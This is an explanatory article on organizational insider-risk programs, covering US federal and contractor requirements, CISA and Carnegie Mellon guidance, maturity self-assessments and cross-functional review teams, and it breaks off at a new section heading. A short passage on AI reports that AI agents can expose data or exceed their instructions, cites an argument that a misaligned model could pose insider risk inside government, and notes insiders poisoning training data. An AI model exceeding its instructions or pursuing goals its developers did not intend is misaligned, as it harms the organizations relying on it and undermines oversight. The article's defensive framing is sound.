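# Insider-risk programs and reporting culture in organizations

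## What an insider-risk program is and who must have one

An insider-risk program is an organization's ongoing effort to detect, assess and respond to the risk that people with authorized access will harm it, on purpose or by mistake. Most of these people are employees, but contractors, vendors and former staff also count. In the United States, federal agencies that handle classified information must have such a program, as must companies that do classified work for them. Other organizations set one up to protect valuable assets from theft or damage.

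The work is half security and half personnel management, and the two conflict. A program needs network logs, access limits and investigators, but it also needs employees who will report a colleague's strange behavior. They have little reason to do so unless they think reporting is safe and does some good. People in the field call that shared expectation a reporting culture. A program endangers this culture if it mostly punishes people, and gives them no reason to report if it never acts. Much of the debate about insider risk is over where a program should fall between these extremes, and whether any of this work reduces the number of incidents.

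### Insider, threat and risk

*Defining Insider Threats*, a web page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes a repair person with a badge and a former employee who remembers the pricing. Older definitions were narrower. Britain's protective-security authority, NPSA, used to apply the word only to people who exploited their legitimate access or intended to, so calling someone an insider was an accusation. Since May 2023 it has applied the word to everyone with access, past or present, partly because its research showed that unintentional acts also cause harm.

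The meaning of "insider threat" is less settled. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a manual from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, defines it as the possibility that someone with access will use that access, maliciously or not, in a way that hurts the organization. NPSA defines it as an insider, or a group of insiders, who intends harm or is likely to cause it. An employee who hears that the company has an "insider threat program" may well think the phrase refers to a person and wonder who it is.

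Gardner and colleagues define insider risk as the likelihood of such a threat coming true together with its impact. A leaked lunch menu is likely but does little harm, while a stolen product design is unlikely but could ruin the company. In 2021 they renamed their "insider threat programs" as "insider risk management programs", mainly because no organization can afford to prevent every incident, so it has to decide which losses it can accept and which assets to protect first. This is sensible, but it assumes that somebody can estimate the likelihoods. In *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, a talk from the same institute, Theis (2020) made reliable measures of likelihood and impact a precondition for the approach, and listed measures of effectiveness among the things programs struggle with.

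Another reason programs replaced predictive threat models with risk management is that serious incidents are so rare, according to *Workforce Protection* (Jaros and Roginski 2024). Such rare incidents are hard to predict. Suppose five people in a workforce of 10,000 will do serious harm, and a screening method correctly flags four of them and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everyone else. The program's list would then include about 500 innocent people along with those four.

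The other motive was how the name sounds to staff. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, advises programs to avoid "insider threat" in their titles because employers generally see employees as enablers of the organization. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry association, also argued in *New Paper Examines Potential Implications of Insider Threat Program Names* (2022) that a program's name affects whether staff support it. Some of this is just marketing. MITRE also recommends "monitoring" over "surveillance", but a different word won't reassure employees for long if the company reads their messages.

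Jaros and Roginski also object to the new term. They argue that "insider risk" still places the risk inside the individual, as if removing the person removed the problem, when conditions in the organization keep producing trouble as employees come and go. They prefer "workforce protection". US government programs have mostly kept "threat", and practitioners at a panel that ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, wrote up used "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. A program's name is therefore weak evidence of how it treats people.

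### Malicious, negligent and manipulated insiders

A malicious insider intends to do harm or to profit from it. An example consistent with CISA's account is an employee who misses a promotion and, in revenge, deletes code to stop the business from running.

A negligent insider knows the rules but ignores them, for instance by holding a secure door open for the next person. CISA distinguishes negligence from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor.

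A manipulated insider helps an outside attacker without knowing it. Theis describes outsiders who get malicious software into a network through a phishing email or a planted USB drive; the insider is the person who clicks the link or plugs in the drive. CISA classifies this as an accident, but it deserves its own category because an adversary is involved. The organization then most needs a quick report from the insider, who has a reason to keep quiet if they expect punishment.

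Some real cases are hard to classify. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) recounts how CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. SecureWorld treats the episode as an example of non-malicious risk. It is also hard to call the upload negligence, which for CISA means ignoring a policy, because the director had an exception.

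Research on insiders probably overrepresents malicious ones. Gardner and colleagues draw on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents that all ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, and careless mistakes seldom lead to either.

### How formal programs began

Formal insider-risk programs across the US government grew out of a leak in the summer of 2010, when WikiLeaks published classified documents that Chelsea Manning, then a soldier, had given it. According to the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, national security staff responded by forming an interagency committee to review how agencies handled such material. The committee's proposals became Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed on October 7, 2011.

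*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to put a senior official in charge of sharing and safeguarding classified information, start a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and report each year on its own compliance. It gave a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence one year to write minimum standards binding on the executive branch. The order also bars the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. That limit is important in an order prompted by Manning's leak, but it would not have helped Manning because it covers only lawful disclosures.

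The White House issued the standards on November 21, 2012, with a presidential memorandum, *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* reported at the time that the government had not made the details public. The details now appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

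Under the standards, an agency must bring together information from counterintelligence, security, human resources, law enforcement and the staff who protect its computer systems, and analyze it centrally. It must be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks. It must train cleared employees, meaning those with access to classified information, within 30 days of when they start work or get that access, and then every year. The files a program can access include polygraph reports, financial disclosures, print logs, payroll records and disciplinary files. Cleared employees sign an acknowledgment that the agency may also monitor them on unclassified networks and may use the results against them. But lawyers and civil liberties officials must help build the program, and only program staff who need the records may see them.

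Under the 2012 policy, if a first review suggests a threat, the program refers the matter to counterintelligence, security, the inspector general or law enforcement. Neither the policy nor the standards provide for counseling or any other help for the employee. An agency may still offer it, because the standards allow "other response actions".

### What cleared contractors must do

Companies with access to classified information come under the same policy by way of a federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*. Each of these "cleared contractors" must have a program that gathers, integrates and reports information pointing to an insider threat. On May 20, 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that inspects them, pulled the duties together in a letter numbered ISL 2026-01. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) has no legal force of its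 own and restates what the regulation already requires:

- The contractor keeps a written plan for deterring and detecting insider threats.
- It appoints a senior official in writing. This person must be an employee and a US citizen, with authority to manage the program and a security clearance as high as the facility's.
- The program gathers and reports indicators of a threat. Cleared employees share the duty to report, including adverse information that could affect a colleague's eligibility for access.
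- Every cleared employee takes awareness training before getting access to classified information and again every year. The people who run the program take a specialized course once.
- The contractor inspects itself every year, insider threat program included. Under the regulation a senior manager then certifies to the government in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has corrected what it found.

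A small firm can set up a program at low cost because the regulation lets one employee serve as both the facility's security officer and the insider threat official, and DCSA points contractors to a sample plan and ready-made courses. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 security violations. These figures cover the whole industrial security manual, not only insider programs. The overseeing agencies' tasks under eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* include verifying that each contractor has appointed its insider threat official and making the contractor monitor and review its program's activities. These checks cover whether the parts of a program exist, but neither the letter nor the two regulations require a contractor to show that its program has prevented anything.

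The duty is also limited to organizations that do classified work. Most private companies do none, so they face no such requirement. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* offers them information and resources, including a guide the agency revised in September 2026, but imposes no requirements. Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have this duty only if they do classified work. Their own commitments are separate from it.

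### Why programs try to act early

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one, and many programs have since adopted its model. Some people bring predispositions to a job, such as a drinking problem, a record of broken rules or ties to an adversary. Then come stresses such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review. The person begins to behave in ways that others notice, with arguments, absences or security violations. The organization ignores the signs or responds clumsily, and a harmful act follows. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using the post to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and once caught he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Risk rises as these factors accumulate,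 but very few employees ever show all of them. A good intervention can take a person off the path, which is the reason to act early. Theis adds that in Carnegie Mellon's collection of incidents the behavioral signs appeared before the technical ones, so a program that waits for a software alert may be too late to prevent harm.

The statistics behind the critical path are weaker evidence than they seem. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92 percent of insiders had been through at least one negative event at work before they gave protected information to a foreign government. But those events included poor reviews and trouble with colleagues, which many harmless employees could also report. Without knowing the rate among people who never did anything wrong, a manager cannot use the 92 percent figure to decide whom to worry about. Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the science "remains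 in its infancy" and that nobody has firmly established its power to predict. The critical path is a poor reason to treat a struggling employee as a suspect, but a decent reason to offer help, which does good even if that employee would never have harmed anyone.

### The working parts

Gardner and colleagues list 14 components of an insider-risk program, most of which serve one process. A concern comes in from a colleague, a manager or the software that records activity on the organization's systems. It goes through a confidential channel to a small cross-functional team, often called the hub, where security, human resources, legal and IT staff combine what they know. The team decides whether the concern has merit and chooses a response, which might be no action, a talk with the manager, a referral to counseling, tighter limits on access, or a formal investigation that ends in dismissal.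 Someone records the decision and the reasons for it.

The other parts of the program support that sequence and set limits on it. The organization needs to know which of its assets matter most and to have written rules on who may look at whose data. Staff need training in what to report and where. Lawyers review the program's actions for privacy and civil liberties problems, and a steering group above the program checks that it follows its own rules and has some effect. Gardner and colleagues also include positive incentives, meaning management practices that give employees reasons to side with the organization. People from existing teams can fill many of these roles as needed, without a separate department, provided the organization has decided before an incident who they are and who has authority to act.

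## Published guidance and maturity models

Companies that do no classified work can combine these parts as they like, and a published guide gives them a starting point. The main guides agree on most of the parts but differ on which harms to cover and how much to emphasize managing people well. Government bodies have also published maturity models, which are checklists for grading how developed a program's practices are. A firm can use one to find gaps in its program, but not to measure whether the program stops insiders from causing harm.

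### CISA's guide and its 2026 revision

CISA first published its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for security and HR staff in 2020 and revised it on September 9, 2026. The guide covers an unusually wide range of harms. Infosecurity Magazine noted that it addresses violence as well as data loss, and that CISA files it under physical security. Monitoring software alone is therefore only part of the insider-risk program CISA describes.

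CISA's method is a continuing cycle of detecting, assessing and managing insider threats. The agency recommends that a hub including privacy staff do the assessing, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). It had already published separate advice on assembling such a team in January 2026, based on a framework called POEM. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes the framework as relevant well beyond critical infrastructure.

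Much of the new material in the guide covers changes in how people work. For remote work, CISA warns about company equipment and documents in people's homes, home internet connections and extra storage devices. It advises employers to review their security procedures, network rules and training for anyone who works outside the main office. These are mostly equipment problems, but remote work also weakens a program because people who see a colleague only on video calls have fewer chances to notice a change in behavior.

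The advice on involuntary departures is more concrete. An employer should coordinate the dismissal with IT and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to the risk, recover its equipment, and prevent the person from re-entering the building without an escort. The qualification about risk matters because escorting every laid-off employee out of the building humiliates many people who would have done nothing. The dismissed chief information officer in Shaw and Sellers's account blamed his later hack on this kind of treatment. His explanation is a convenient excuse, but treating dismissed employees courteously takes little effort.

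Press accounts conflict on what the AI material covers. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld both report that it covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, for instance with deepfakes. Security Today reports that CISA also warns that insiders with privileged access could poison the data that trains a model, alter the model's parameters, or put sensitive information into AI tools their employer hasn't approved. It says CISA recommends training employees on AI use, securing the tools already in place, classifying sensitive data and reviewing the agreements that govern AI systems. The narrower description matches what CISA said when it announced the revision, but Security Today's account is detailed enough that it probably reflects the guide itself.

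On either account, the insiders in the guide are people. AI agents, software that uses access to company systems to carry out tasks on its own, can also expose data or exceed their instructions, and SecureWorld identifies their omission as the main gap in the revision. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at SailPoint, argued in the same article that AI agents now belong in the definition of an insider, though his company sells software for managing AI agents' accounts. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) similarly argues that in government agencies, a model whose goals depart from what its developers intended could pose the same risk as a human official, and that existing insider-risk policies do not yet address this risk.

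CISA covers AI agents in a separate document, published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and NIST, the US standards institute. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Limits on access work on both software and people, but separate guidance is reasonable because much of an insider-risk program consists of counseling, fair discipline and persuading colleagues to speak up, none of which applies to an agent.

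The revision also adds new case studies and statistics (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*). CISA cites an average annualized cost of $17.4 million for insider incidents in 2024, up from $16.2 million the year before, and an average of 81 days to contain an incident. A security manager can use these figures to support a budget request, but they don't show how much of that cost a program would have saved.

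### Carnegie Mellon, British and industry guidance

Carnegie Mellon's *Common Sense Guide* is more technical. Many of the 22 practices in its seventh edition concern systems and data, such as strict control of passwords and privileged accounts, separation of duties, secure backups, and limits on how data can leave the network. Others concern management, such as anticipating trouble in the workplace and arranging work to reduce stress and mistakes. According to American Security Today's *New CERT ‘Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats’ Released*, an earlier edition showed which of six groups each practice concerned: HR, legal, physical security, data owners, IT and software engineering. This is useful in a long manual because a security manager has no power to change how supervisors assign work. The guide is based on incidents that include few careless mistakes, so its technical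 advice probably suits deliberate theft and sabotage better.

British guidance focuses more on the job a person holds. NPSA recommends role-based risk assessment, in which an organization works out what harm someone in each post could do with that post's access, then sets controls to match. A payroll clerk and a systems administrator are therefore subject to different controls, even if neither has done anything suspicious. NPSA's wider model of personnel security has seven parts: governance and leadership, risk assessment, screening before employment, continuing security during employment, monitoring, investigation and discipline, and security culture.

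Only one of those seven parts is about hiring, and some evidence supports that balance. NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, examined more than 120 British cases in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) and found that only 6 percent involved someone who had joined the organization intending to abuse their access. The true share may be higher, since professional spies are presumably better than other insiders at avoiding discovery. But vetting can't detect an intention that someone forms after being hired, so an employer that relies on it alone will still miss most cases.

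Industry bodies tend to fit insider risk into systems their members already run. SIFMA, a trade association for US securities firms and banks, arranges its *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* around five functions from NIST's cybersecurity framework: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A bank that already reports on cybersecurity under these headings can add insider risk without a new structure. But the headings suit data theft better than an employee in distress, so a bank that follows them closely could end up running the program as a branch of its cybersecurity department, with little involvement from HR. For factories, CISA and DCSA wrote the *Insider Threats Programs for the Critical Manufacturing Sector Implementation Guide*, which lists protecting the workforce's privacy among the purposes of a program, alongside detecting and deterring threats.

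### The federal maturity framework

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which wrote the federal minimum standards, published its *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* in 2018. It is for agencies that already meet those standards and want to go further. It has 19 elements under six headings, which largely follow the topics of the standards themselves:

- program leadership
- program personnel
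- employee training and awareness
- access to information
- monitoring of user activity
- integration and analysis of information, and response

Under leadership, for instance, an agency should use metrics to track its progress and find weak spots. Under monitoring, it should extend its coverage beyond the classified networks that the standards require it to watch. The most ambitious elements are under the last heading, including behavioral science methods, case-management software, and a system that scores employees for risk. Such scores will produce many false alarms, like any other attempt to predict rare incidents.

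The framework has no maturity levels or total score. Each agency judges its own progress on each element. This discourages agencies from chasing a grade, but makes it hard to compare them or tell whether one has improved.

### How CISA's self-assessment turns answers into a level

CISA's own tool, the Insider Risk Management Program Evaluation or IRMPE, does produce grades. CISA's *Insider Risk Management Program Evaluation (IRMPE) Self-Assessment User Guide* (2021) describes it as a form that one knowledgeable person or a small team can complete in about four hours. It concentrates on the cybersecurity risk from insiders, so it is narrower than the agency's main guide, with its attention to violence. The questions about practices fall into three domains:

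- *Program Management* has 24 questions, on whether the organization knows its critical assets, has a policy on insider risk and oversees the program.
- *Personnel and Training* has 12, on awareness training for all staff, specialized training for the hub and the people who work with it, and coverage of insider risk when new employees start.
- *Data Collection and Analysis* has 31, on incident reporting, forensics, behavioral analytics, the response to incidents and compliance with the law.

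The user answers each question Yes, Incomplete or No. Yes means the organization currently performs the practice in full. A practice doesn't count if it is still in preparation or has lapsed, for example because the analytics software is too out of date to use. Another 39 questions cover how firmly established the practices are. This brings the total to 106 questions in four hours, a little over two minutes each.

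The form then works out a maturity level from 0 to 5 for each domain:

1. A practice counts as performed only if the answer is Yes. Incomplete, No and a blank all count as not performed.
2. The practices form groups called goals, 20 in all. The organization achieves a goal only if it performs every practice in it.
3. A domain reaches level 1 if the organization achieves all of its goals. Otherwise it stays at level 0.
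4. To reach any higher level, the organization must answer Yes to every question for that level and must already have reached the level below.

Level 2 ("planned") requires a policy, a documented plan, support from the people involved, and relevant standards. Level 3 ("managed") requires oversight, qualified staff and enough money for the practices. At level 4 ("measured"), the organization periodically evaluates whether the practices are effective, checks them against its plan and reviews them with senior managers. At level 5 ("defined"), operating units adapt the practices to their own needs and share what they learn.

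A hypothetical software firm with 300 employees has spent heavily on monitoring. It has good logs, analysts who know how to read them and a clear procedure for responding to alerts. But its training is patchy. Permanent staff take a yearly course but contractors don't, and new employees hear nothing about insider risk when they start.

| Domain | Practices performed | What holds it back | Level |
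|---|---|---|---|
| Program Management | 24 of 24 | Too little funding, a level 3 requirement | 2 |
| Personnel and Training | 10 of 12 | Contractors untrained (Incomplete); nothing for new staff (No) | 0 |
| Data Collection and Analysis | 31 of 31 | No evaluation of effectiveness, a level 4 requirement | 3 |

The levels are a poor guide to how much work remains. The firm gets a 0 for training, the same as a firm that trains nobody, although it performs ten of the twelve practices. Its senior managers also review the program every year, which is a level 4 practice, but this doesn't raise its Program Management level while the firm falls short at level 3. If the firm already has a training plan that meets every level 2 requirement, it could go from 0 to 2 in training at once by including contractors in the course and adding a short session for new employees.

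Still, they point this firm to the right problem. The form does not average the domains, so excellent monitoring can't offset weak training. Behavioral signs tend to come before technical ones, so this firm's contractors may be the first to see a warning and have no idea what to do with it. One of the basic rules in CISA's user guide is even stricter. It makes level 1 depend on achieving the goals in all three domains, which would put the whole firm at 0. The detailed scoring steps and the sample results treat each domain separately, which is the more useful reading.

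### What a score can and cannot show

A good score on CISA's self-assessment is evidence that certain practices exist, but it rests on the judgment of the person who filled in the form. That person may well run the program, and nobody outside the organization checks the answers. The form gives criteria for answering Yes to each question and examples of documents that could serve as proof, so a careful user can be fairly objective. However, one person could also complete it in an afternoon, choosing answers to please management. CISA calls the levels an approximation, more useful for comparing domains than for showing an exact level of capability, and warns that the results describe a single point in time.

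The score can't show whether a program reduced harm. Level 4 comes closest because it requires an organization to evaluate whether its practices are effective, but the organization meets that requirement by carrying out the evaluation, whatever the result. It can answer Yes even if it finds that nobody uses the reporting channel and that data thefts have doubled since the program began. Measuring a reduction in harm requires data on incidents and something to compare them with, and the form collects neither.

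A maturity level also indicates little about how a program treats people. A firm that offers troubled employees help and a firm that dismisses them on the first complaint could both have a documented, well-funded procedure for responding to incidents. CISA's user guide is inconsistent about deterrence. It describes a fictional healthcare software company at level 2 whose policy considers "both positive and negative deterrence" and promotes its employee assistance program, the confidential counseling an employer pays for. But the guide's glossary uses a definition drawn from a Defense Department source, which describes deterrence as prevention through fear of the consequences. That definition excludes positive deterrence, which relies on good management instead of fear.

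### Why a small firm may stop below the top

A low level is sometimes the right choice. CISA sets no required level for any industry and says that aiming for the top in every domain may not be optimal. A typical first target is level 2 in every domain, after which an organization improves where its own risks justify it. Level 5 hardly makes sense for a 30-person design studio in one office, since it has no separate operating units to adapt the practices or share lessons. The studio could reach level 4, but the hours needed for formal evaluations might be better spent removing old accounts and checking who can open client files.

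How far an organization should go depends on more than its size. A company of 30 people that holds one extremely valuable secret may have good reason to go further than a retailer with 3,000. Regulations in some places also limit what an employer may monitor, so a firm there may have to answer No to a question and accept that answer.

CISA offers two ways to choose a target. A newcomer can complete the assessment first, then decide which of the practices marked No or Incomplete the business needs. A more experienced organization can review the practices and pick the ones it needs before completing the assessment. The first way is quicker and produces a list of gaps, but a firm using it may be tempted to decide that whatever it lacks is unnecessary. The second is therefore safer for a firm with the patience for it.

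## The cross-functional hub: members, authority and information

An insider-risk program depends on people in different departments telling one another what they know. Suppose an HR manager at a pump manufacturer knows that an engineer, Colin, has filed a grievance over a lost promotion. An IT analyst can see that Colin downloaded far more drawings than usual on the last two weekends. His team leader has noticed that he no longer speaks in meetings. Each fact has an innocent explanation, so none of the three has much reason to raise an alarm. Together the facts justify a closer look, but nobody will take one if the three never share what they know. The cross-functional hub, which CISA calls a threat management team, exists to bring such facts together and compare them.

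HR often knows the most about an employee's troubles. CISA's *HR's Role in Preventing Insider Threats* (2024) lists conflicts with supervisors, skipped security training, suspensions and pay cuts, threats on social media, and stress over money or disappointed expectations. Little of this appears in a network log. But many harmless employees have the same troubles, so the hub also needs to know what the person has done with the company's systems.

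Sharing information can also clear someone. Colin's manager may have asked him to download those drawings, which neither IT nor HR would know. Clearing people is at least as good a reason to have a hub as catching thieves, since most of the people it reviews will have done nothing wrong. Contractors are harder to assess fairly because the firm that employs them usually holds their complaints and disciplinary records.

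### Who belongs to the hub and what they may share

According to Inside Privacy, CISA's January 2026 guidance on building a hub suggests drawing on insider threat analysts, HR, lawyers, information security, physical security and operations. When a case calls for it, the hub can add outsiders, including police, investigators, screening firms, and medical or mental health professionals. The table below shows a typical membership for a US company, and its last column combines legal limits with sensible policy.

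| Member | What they contribute | What they may share |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Badge records, past incidents, skill at interviewing | Its own records, where they bear on the concern |
| HR | Grievances, discipline, planned departures | Answers to specific questions, but no medical information |
| Legal | What the company may do and what evidence it must keep | Legal advice, to the few people who need it |
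| IT | Records of logins, downloads and devices | Activity records that the monitoring policy covers; message contents only with further approval |
| Privacy | Whether a request for data goes too far | Its opinion of the request, usually without seeing the data |
| Behavioral specialist | Whether conduct suggests distress, danger or neither | A professional opinion, but nothing learned from treating the person |
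| Business leader | What the person's job involves and what the data is worth | Work assignments and project plans |

Health information has some of the strictest limits. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must keep the medical information it collects from employees in separate, confidential files, which only a few people may see for specific purposes. HR can therefore tell the hub that it approved an absence, but not that the employee was being treated for depression. Counselors in an employee assistance program should stay out of the hub, because employees would stop calling them if they joined.

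Other limits depend on the record and the country. Debt is one of the stresses on the critical path, but a US employer generally needs an employee's written permission to obtain a credit report. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis and a stated purpose to process staff data. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, also has a say over monitoring technology. A company with an office in Munich therefore can't simply give its American analysts the same access to that office's logs as they have to logs in the US.

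The privacy officer is the member a small company is most likely to leave out. Inside Privacy's account of the January guidance doesn't list one among the internal members, although it says the team should train in data privacy. CISA's September revision of its main guide does include privacy staff. A lawyer can cover the role, but the lawyer's client is the company. Someone in the hub should be responsible for asking whether it needs a given piece of information.

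### CISA's POEM framework

The January guidance is an infographic for critical infrastructure companies and state and local governments. It divides the work of building a hub into four phases: Plan, Organize, Execute and Maintain.

In the planning phase, the organization identifies its critical assets, decides how much risk it will tolerate, defines the team's purpose and sets up channels for reports. The purpose usually gets too little thought. A hub with no written limits can end up handling every complaint about lateness, and people will then hesitate to report a colleague who only needs a private talk with a manager.

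In the organizing phase, the team raises awareness among employees, encourages them to report, and supports departments that come across a possible threat. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* adds that the framework encourages organizations to choose members and set procedures before an incident. Otherwise, managers may disagree during an incident about whether IT can lock an employee's account.

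For execution, the daily running of the program, *CISA Issues New Guidance to Address Insider Threats* (Edwards, 2026) lists mandatory training, shared processes for analysis and response, and a central point that gathers and reviews information. A shared process can be as simple as an automatic request to IT, sent when HR schedules a dismissal, to end the person's access at a set hour. CISA also tells teams to consult lawyers at this stage about federal, state and local law.

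The organization maintains the team by continuing to train it, revising policies, asking employees for feedback, using outside help and extending its precautions to new lines of business. Feedback is the easiest of these to neglect, because the team hears constantly from managers who want something done and much less often from employees it investigated and cleared.

CISA also advises teams to have clear leadership, meet routinely and share personal information only with people who need it. Inside Privacy reports the agency's view that such teams can reduce the frequency and damage of insider threats, but gives no figures to support it. Outside cybersecurity, several states have since 2020 required schools to set up threat-response programs that include similar multidisciplinary teams.

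### One report, from intake to an open case

The pump manufacturer has 900 employees. Its hub has a program manager, one analyst, and members from other departments who each give it a few hours a month. On a Monday, Colin's team leader, Ruth, fills in the program's reporting form. She writes that Colin has hardly spoken in meetings since he lost the promotion, that he came in on two recent Sundays, and that he told a colleague the company would soon find out what he was worth.

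The analyst logs the report that day, keeping what Ruth saw and heard separate from what she suspects. Only the analyst and the program manager can open the entry, and the system records each time they do. If Ruth had described a threat to hurt someone, the analyst would have called security before logging the report. The analyst also checks whether anyone on the hub has a personal stake in the case. The HR member is handling Colin's grievance, so another HR manager takes her place.

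The analyst first checks only whether there are earlier reports about Colin and what his job lets him open. There are no earlier reports, but he can open the drawings for the company's most valuable pump. The program manager proposes a limited inquiry, and the lawyer and the privacy officer approve its questions in writing.

HR answers two questions without handing over Colin's file. He has an open grievance, and HR has no record that anyone approved Sunday work. IT shares download counts but not the files' contents. Colin downloaded 1,900 drawings over two weekends, while engineers in the same job typically download about 200 a month. The head of engineering explains that she had asked him to prepare 1,600 of the drawings for a new supplier and forgot to tell HR about the extra hours. The other 300 are for a pump he has never worked on.

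The hub meets the following week and opens a case limited to the 300 drawings. It will decide how serious the matter is when it knows more. The company's senior official for insider risk signs the decision, and the lawyer countersigns to confirm that the inquiry has a lawful purpose. Colin's grievance goes ahead separately, and the hub has no say in the result. If the head of engineering had accounted for all 1,900 drawings, the hub would have closed the matter and set a date for deleting the records.

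| Stage | Records the hub can use | Who sees them | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The report | Analyst and program manager | Nobody |
| First look | Earlier reports, job title, access rights | Analyst and program manager | Analyst |
| Limited inquiry | HR's answers, download counts, badge times | Analyst, program manager, lawyer and privacy officer | Program manager, lawyer and privacy officer |
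| Decision | A short written summary | Hub members with no stake in the matter | Senior official and lawyer |
| Open case | Files, work email, relevant parts of the personnel file | A named case team | Senior official and lawyer, separately for each kind of record |

The tiers are one way to apply CISA's advice on need-to-know sharing, though no regulation prescribes these exact tiers. They also cause delay, and Colin could copy the 300 drawings to a personal drive while the hub waits to meet. In the meantime, the company can block bulk copying for the whole engineering department, which protects the drawings without treating Colin as guilty.

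### What the hub can decide for itself

CISA's descriptions leave some doubt about how much power a hub has. Its fact sheet for HR calls the team a "governing body", but its *Managing Insider Threats* has the team "recommend and coordinate approved measures" when someone appears to have the motive and ability to do harm, which implies that someone else approves them.

One workable division of authority lets the hub take small, reversible steps on its own, such as preserving logs or asking a manager a question, while a named executive decides on suspension, dismissal or a call to the police. The company should put this division in writing and name a deputy for each role. If nobody knows who has the authority to suspend an account, the decision tends to fall to whoever has the access to do it, usually IT or security.

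### Reporting lines and their conflicts of interest

The executive above the hub influences which cases it pursues. A chief security officer has investigators on hand and can act quickly at night, but security may be partly to blame for the incident. Colin could open drawings for a pump he had never worked on, so somebody gave him more access than he needed. A security chief responsible for access has a reason to focus on Colin's motives rather than on that mistake. At small defense contractors, the hub often reports to security by default, because the security officer can also run the program.

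A general counsel is more likely to ask whether the company is allowed to examine an employee's activity before anyone does so. But the lawyer's job is to protect the company, and when an employee has accused it of breaking the law, having that employee leave quietly may look like the easiest way to do that. Lawyers can also discourage people from putting things in writing, which leaves a later reviewer with no record to check.

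HR is better placed to offer help early, but it may have run the process that upset the employee. At the pump manufacturer, HR organized the promotion round that Colin is disputing. If the program reported to HR, HR would oversee an inquiry into someone who is complaining about its work.

A risk committee spreads the decision among several executives, so no single department controls it. But a committee that meets only once a quarter can't run a case, and its members may protect their own people. A sales director, for example, is unlikely to welcome an inquiry into the company's best salesperson. Committees are more useful for checking a sample of closed cases and settling disputes between departments.

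For a company large enough to choose, the least bad arrangement is probably a program manager who reports to the general counsel and has direct access to the board, with a risk committee reviewing the work. The general counsel's conflict of interest is most serious when the company itself is accused, and the hub can usually recognize those cases early and send them to outside counsel. Security's conflict can arise in almost any data theft, because there is nearly always a question about who allowed the access.

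None of these reporting lines works when the report is about the executive at the top of it. The chief information officer in Shaw and Sellers's account used his post to monitor other executives' communications. A hub investigating him through the usual channels would have had to ask his staff for the evidence, and he might well have read the request. So the company needs to agree on a separate route in advance. A report about a senior executive should go to an independent director, who hires outside lawyers and investigators. Someone outside the executive's chain of command should preserve the logs, and the case system should block access by the executive and everyone who reports to them. The same route has to cover reports about the general counsel and the hub's leader.

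### Where hubs fail

The people who run insider-risk programs complain about getting other departments to cooperate. In 2021 CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, published an exploratory survey of practitioners from a group that meets regularly to discuss insider threats. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* (Moore, Gardner and Rousseau, 2022) reports that the survey found collaboration and data sharing across departments to be important challenges, but gives no percentages. The respondents were program staff, who would naturally notice other departments' reluctance more than their own, and HR directors might have said instead that security asks for too much.

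Moore and colleagues also note that some HR groups may resist becoming too involved. Their wariness is reasonable, because employees will confide less in a department they think passes everything to security. The paper suggests approaching HR with work it already wants to do, such as training supervisors to be more supportive. This may well persuade HR to take part, but it doesn't settle which records HR should open to the hub, and written tiers of access probably do more to reassure a cautious HR director. Moore and colleagues also want senior executives to back data sharing openly, which matters because a hub member from IT can't spare an analyst's time if the head of IT objects.

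Weak evidence suggests that broader programs do better. A survey of 300 US security and compliance professionals, which Microsoft commissioned, found a strong connection between how holistic a program was and its success. But the respondents have reason to think well of programs they helped build, and Microsoft sells insider-risk software. Companies with more money might also have both broader programs and fewer problems. Microsoft says it moved from a fragmented approach to a holistic one, with more support from its leaders and privacy built in from the start.

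The CyLab survey also found significant concern about relying too much on command-and control measures, meaning the rules, technical limits, monitoring and sanctions that press employees to comply. Respondents worried about infringing employees' rights, hindering their work, losing their trust and driving valued people away. The study concluded that managers should hold people accountable but also recognize when the workplace itself is making the threat worse. A security team acting alone is poorly placed to recognize this, because it controls monitoring and badges but not promotions or workloads. At the pump manufacturer, such a team would have seen a resentful engineer and 1,900 downloads, and might have suspended him before learning that 1,600 of them were part of his job.

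## How colleagues report worrying behavior, and why they often do not

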